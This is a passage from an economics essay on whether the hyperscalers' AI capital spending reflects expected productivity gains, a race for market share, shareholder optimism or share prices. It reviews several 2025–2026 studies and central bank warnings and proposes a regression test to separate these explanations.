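The implied gains are still large, which Wachter and Wachter take as support for their result. But a sole survivor would also inherit its rivals' customers. Amazon would need 2.4 times its old capital to serve everyone, even if AI had not raised productivity, and its spending implies a multiple of only 2.0. The other four firms' spending also implies a smaller multiple than they would need to serve everyone. Firms that hoped to take over their rivals' business could therefore have spent this much without expecting any productivity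 gain. No firm expects to win everything, and a cloud company can't easily take over Meta's advertising business, but a race could still account for much more of the 2.7 than the calculation suggests.

As a rough estimate, the BIS method gives a productivity gain of 1.9 instead of 2.7 if only two thirds of the spending is justified, and 1.2 if only one third is.

The figure also depends heavily on the estimate for 2027, which makes up about $1,090 billion of the $2,452 billion in the calculation. No firm had published a formal forecast for that year. If the calculation stops at the end of 2026, the implied gain is 2.0.

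Economists who add up the time AI saves on particular tasks usually expect much less. Wachter and Wachter cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. Their own mildest scenario adds 5 percentage points to American economic output by 2030. Managers may know more about coming models than studies of today's tasks can show, or they may be building partly for reasons unrelated to productivity.

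### What companies tell their shareholders

*Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco study by the economists Aakash Kalyani and Huiyu Li, measures how positively managers talk about AI. It covers the quarterly earnings calls of listed American companies from 2012 to the third quarter of 2025. Each call's score is the number of positive words minus the number of negative words in sentences that mention AI, divided by the total number of sentences in the call. The study classes a company as "AI-positive" in a quarter if its score was more than one standard deviation above the average for the whole period.

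Almost none of the companies passed this test in 2016, but almost 25% did by the end. In the first three quarters of 2025, capex at AI-positive companies grew about 25 percentage points faster than at the others. Since the start of 2024, AI-positive companies had accounted for all the growth in listed companies' capex, while the others had cut theirs slightly.

Kalyani and Li conclude that the largest companies appear to be responding to current and expected demand from smaller companies and consumers. Their main evidence is what the companies told shareholders on earnings calls. Alphabet, for instance, said it was investing because of demand from cloud customers and other opportunities for growth. This may well be true, and Alphabet's cloud sales have since doubled. But companies also use these calls to impress shareholders. Managers catering to investors would talk up AI demand and raise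 capex, producing the same pattern.

The influence could also run from spending to words, since a company that builds data centres has to discuss them on its calls.

The sample is also much smaller than it looks. AI-positive companies' capex grew by 11% in 2025, and the largest 1% of companies contributed 10 percentage points of that, mostly through the four hyperscalers. Data on the thousands of other companies therefore does little to explain why those four built so much. It does suggest that optimism alone doesn't make a company build. Apple, for example, counted as AI-positive in 2025 but built very little.

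Customers' own calls would be better evidence, because a company that buys AI has less reason to exaggerate how much a cloud company can sell. Kalyani and Li found that smaller AI-positive companies talked about using AI to develop products and serve customers. The next step would be to measure how much those companies pay for AI.

### Shares that rise when people use more AI

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 24 November 2026) uses share prices to measure how much each company stands to gain or lose from AI. It also combines growth in tokens, spending and daily users into one index of AI use, based on weekly figures from OpenRouter. Millions of people use hundreds of AI models through OpenRouter, which handles about 2% of the world's tokens.

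They then measured each share's sensitivity to AI use, meaning how its price moved in weeks when AI use grew quickly, after allowing for the market as a whole. The measurement covered the 26 weeks just before 29 September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a tool that lets AI carry out long programming tasks by itself. They compared each company's capex in the next three financial quarters with the same quarters a year earlier.

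Companies whose sensitivity was one standard deviation higher increased capex by about 9.6% more. The comparison covers 1,323 companies and adjusts for industry, size, past returns and valuation relative to accounting value. The result is very unlikely to be due to chance. Research spending showed no clear relationship with sensitivity after the same adjustments.

A rise in a company's share price can predict investment without helping to cause it. For example, investors in a company that makes cooling equipment for data centres know that its orders rise when people use more AI, so its shares go up in weeks when use jumps. If AI use keeps growing, the orders arrive and the company builds a factory to meet them.

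The stock market might also have caused the investment. AI use through OpenRouter grew almost ninefold between September 2025 and June 2026. If a company's shares rose on that news, it could have sold new shares at a good price and built a factory it couldn't otherwise have afforded. Or its managers could have noticed that investors liked AI projects and chosen one to please them. Borri and colleagues would have found the same relationship in either case.

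They recognise a version of this problem in their main results, which concern job advertisements, because a company's prospects could affect both its shares and its hiring. They measured each company's sensitivity before the Claude Code release and compared what happened afterwards. Later share-price movements therefore can't affect the measure, but it can still reflect what investors already knew about the company's plans. The release is also less useful for studying capex than jobs. Once they allowed for sensitivity to AI use in general, sensitivity to the use of AI agents, which the release was meant to capture, no longer predicted capex.

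The relationship between share prices and investment is too weak to account for the hyperscalers' boom. To predict growth like the 75% that the four plan for 2026, a company's investment would have to be about six standard deviations more sensitive to share prices than average. Economists could make better use of the data by splitting the companies by whether they need outside money, as Baker and colleagues did, and checking whether the relationship is stronger among those that do. They could also check whether the companies that built most later had poor share returns, as Polk and Sapienza did to look for overpricing.

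### Warnings about AI share prices

Officials have worried about AI valuations for more than a year. In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said the risk of a sharp market correction had increased. In the same week Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, compared share valuations with those of the internet boom 25 years earlier.

*Financing the AI boom*, a January 2026 BIS bulletin by Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, pointed out that share prices had risen far above what bond investors were willing to pay for AI companies' debt. It judged the risks to the financial system moderate, but said the boom could last only if AI firms met high earnings expectations. The gap between share and bond prices isn't necessarily a mistake, because great uncertainty can make shares worth more and bonds worth less. Shareholders gain if AI is hugely profitable, while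 bondholders get only their fixed payments.

BIS gave a stronger warning in its annual report in June. The prices of the largest American shares implied long-run profit growth well above what companies had achieved in recent history, and often above even that of some fast-growing technology firms. The reward investors receive for taking risk had also shrunk since the pandemic. BIS noted that households now hold far more of their wealth in shares, so a crash would cut their spending more than in the past. Lichtenberg (2026), covering the report for Fortune in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*, noted that BIS stopped short of calling the boom a bubble.

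A month later, the BIS bulletin *AI and the global economy* (2026) described the investment as increasingly financed by debt and its productivity gains as uncertain.

Such warnings are a poor guide to timing. Goswami points out that Alan Greenspan, then head of the American central bank, warned of "irrational exuberance" in 1996, more than three years before technology shares peaked. The warnings also don't show why companies are building, since shares can be too expensive even when companies are building to meet real orders. The BIS attributes the risk of overbuilding to competition, and warns that disappointing returns could make investors withdraw their money. On this account, share prices would matter more in ending such a boom than in starting it.

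### A test that could separate the explanations

An economist who wanted to separate these explanations would need share prices that moved for reasons unconnected with AI, and could then estimate

change in planned spending = *a* × (unrelated share-price move) + *b* × (change in the firm's orders) + *c* × (change in rivals' plans)

If high share prices raise spending by making building cheap to fund, *a* should be positive for firms that need outside money and close to zero for the others. If managers cater to investors, *a* should also be positive for firms with plenty of cash. *b* would measure the effect of present demand. *c* would pick up a race if firms changed their plans before their own orders changed. Planned spending should mean next year's forecast and newly signed contracts.

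It is hard to find share-price moves that are unrelated to demand for computing. Alphabet's fall in October came mainly from its search business, which AI assistants may be weakening, so the fall may be linked to that demand. The New Mexico judge's order that Meta pay $25 billion is unrelated to demand for computing, but it would take cash that Meta might otherwise spend on chips. Microsoft's 2.5% fall on 13 November, over competition for its office software, was probably too small to change any spending plans.

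Forced selling by investment funds would give a cleaner test of whether share prices drive spending. When savers withdraw money from a fund, it has to sell some of its shares, whatever its managers think of the companies. If a few large funds did this at once, some companies' shares would fall more than others' just because those funds owned them. An economist could then compare the spending plans of companies that had similar orders but whose shares fell by different amounts.

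The same problem affects the test for a race. A firm and its rivals may all cut back because they have noticed weaker demand. A better test would use a firm that cut back because it lost a building permit or a grid connection. In the simple contest above, its rivals would respond by building more, to take a larger share of the market.

The small number of companies would limit such a test. BloombergNEF follows the 14 largest listed data-centre developers, which would provide 56 quarterly observations a year. A few years of data might be enough to measure the funding effect, since many of the companies rely on outside money. But the sample would include too few cash-rich builders to measure catering with much confidence.
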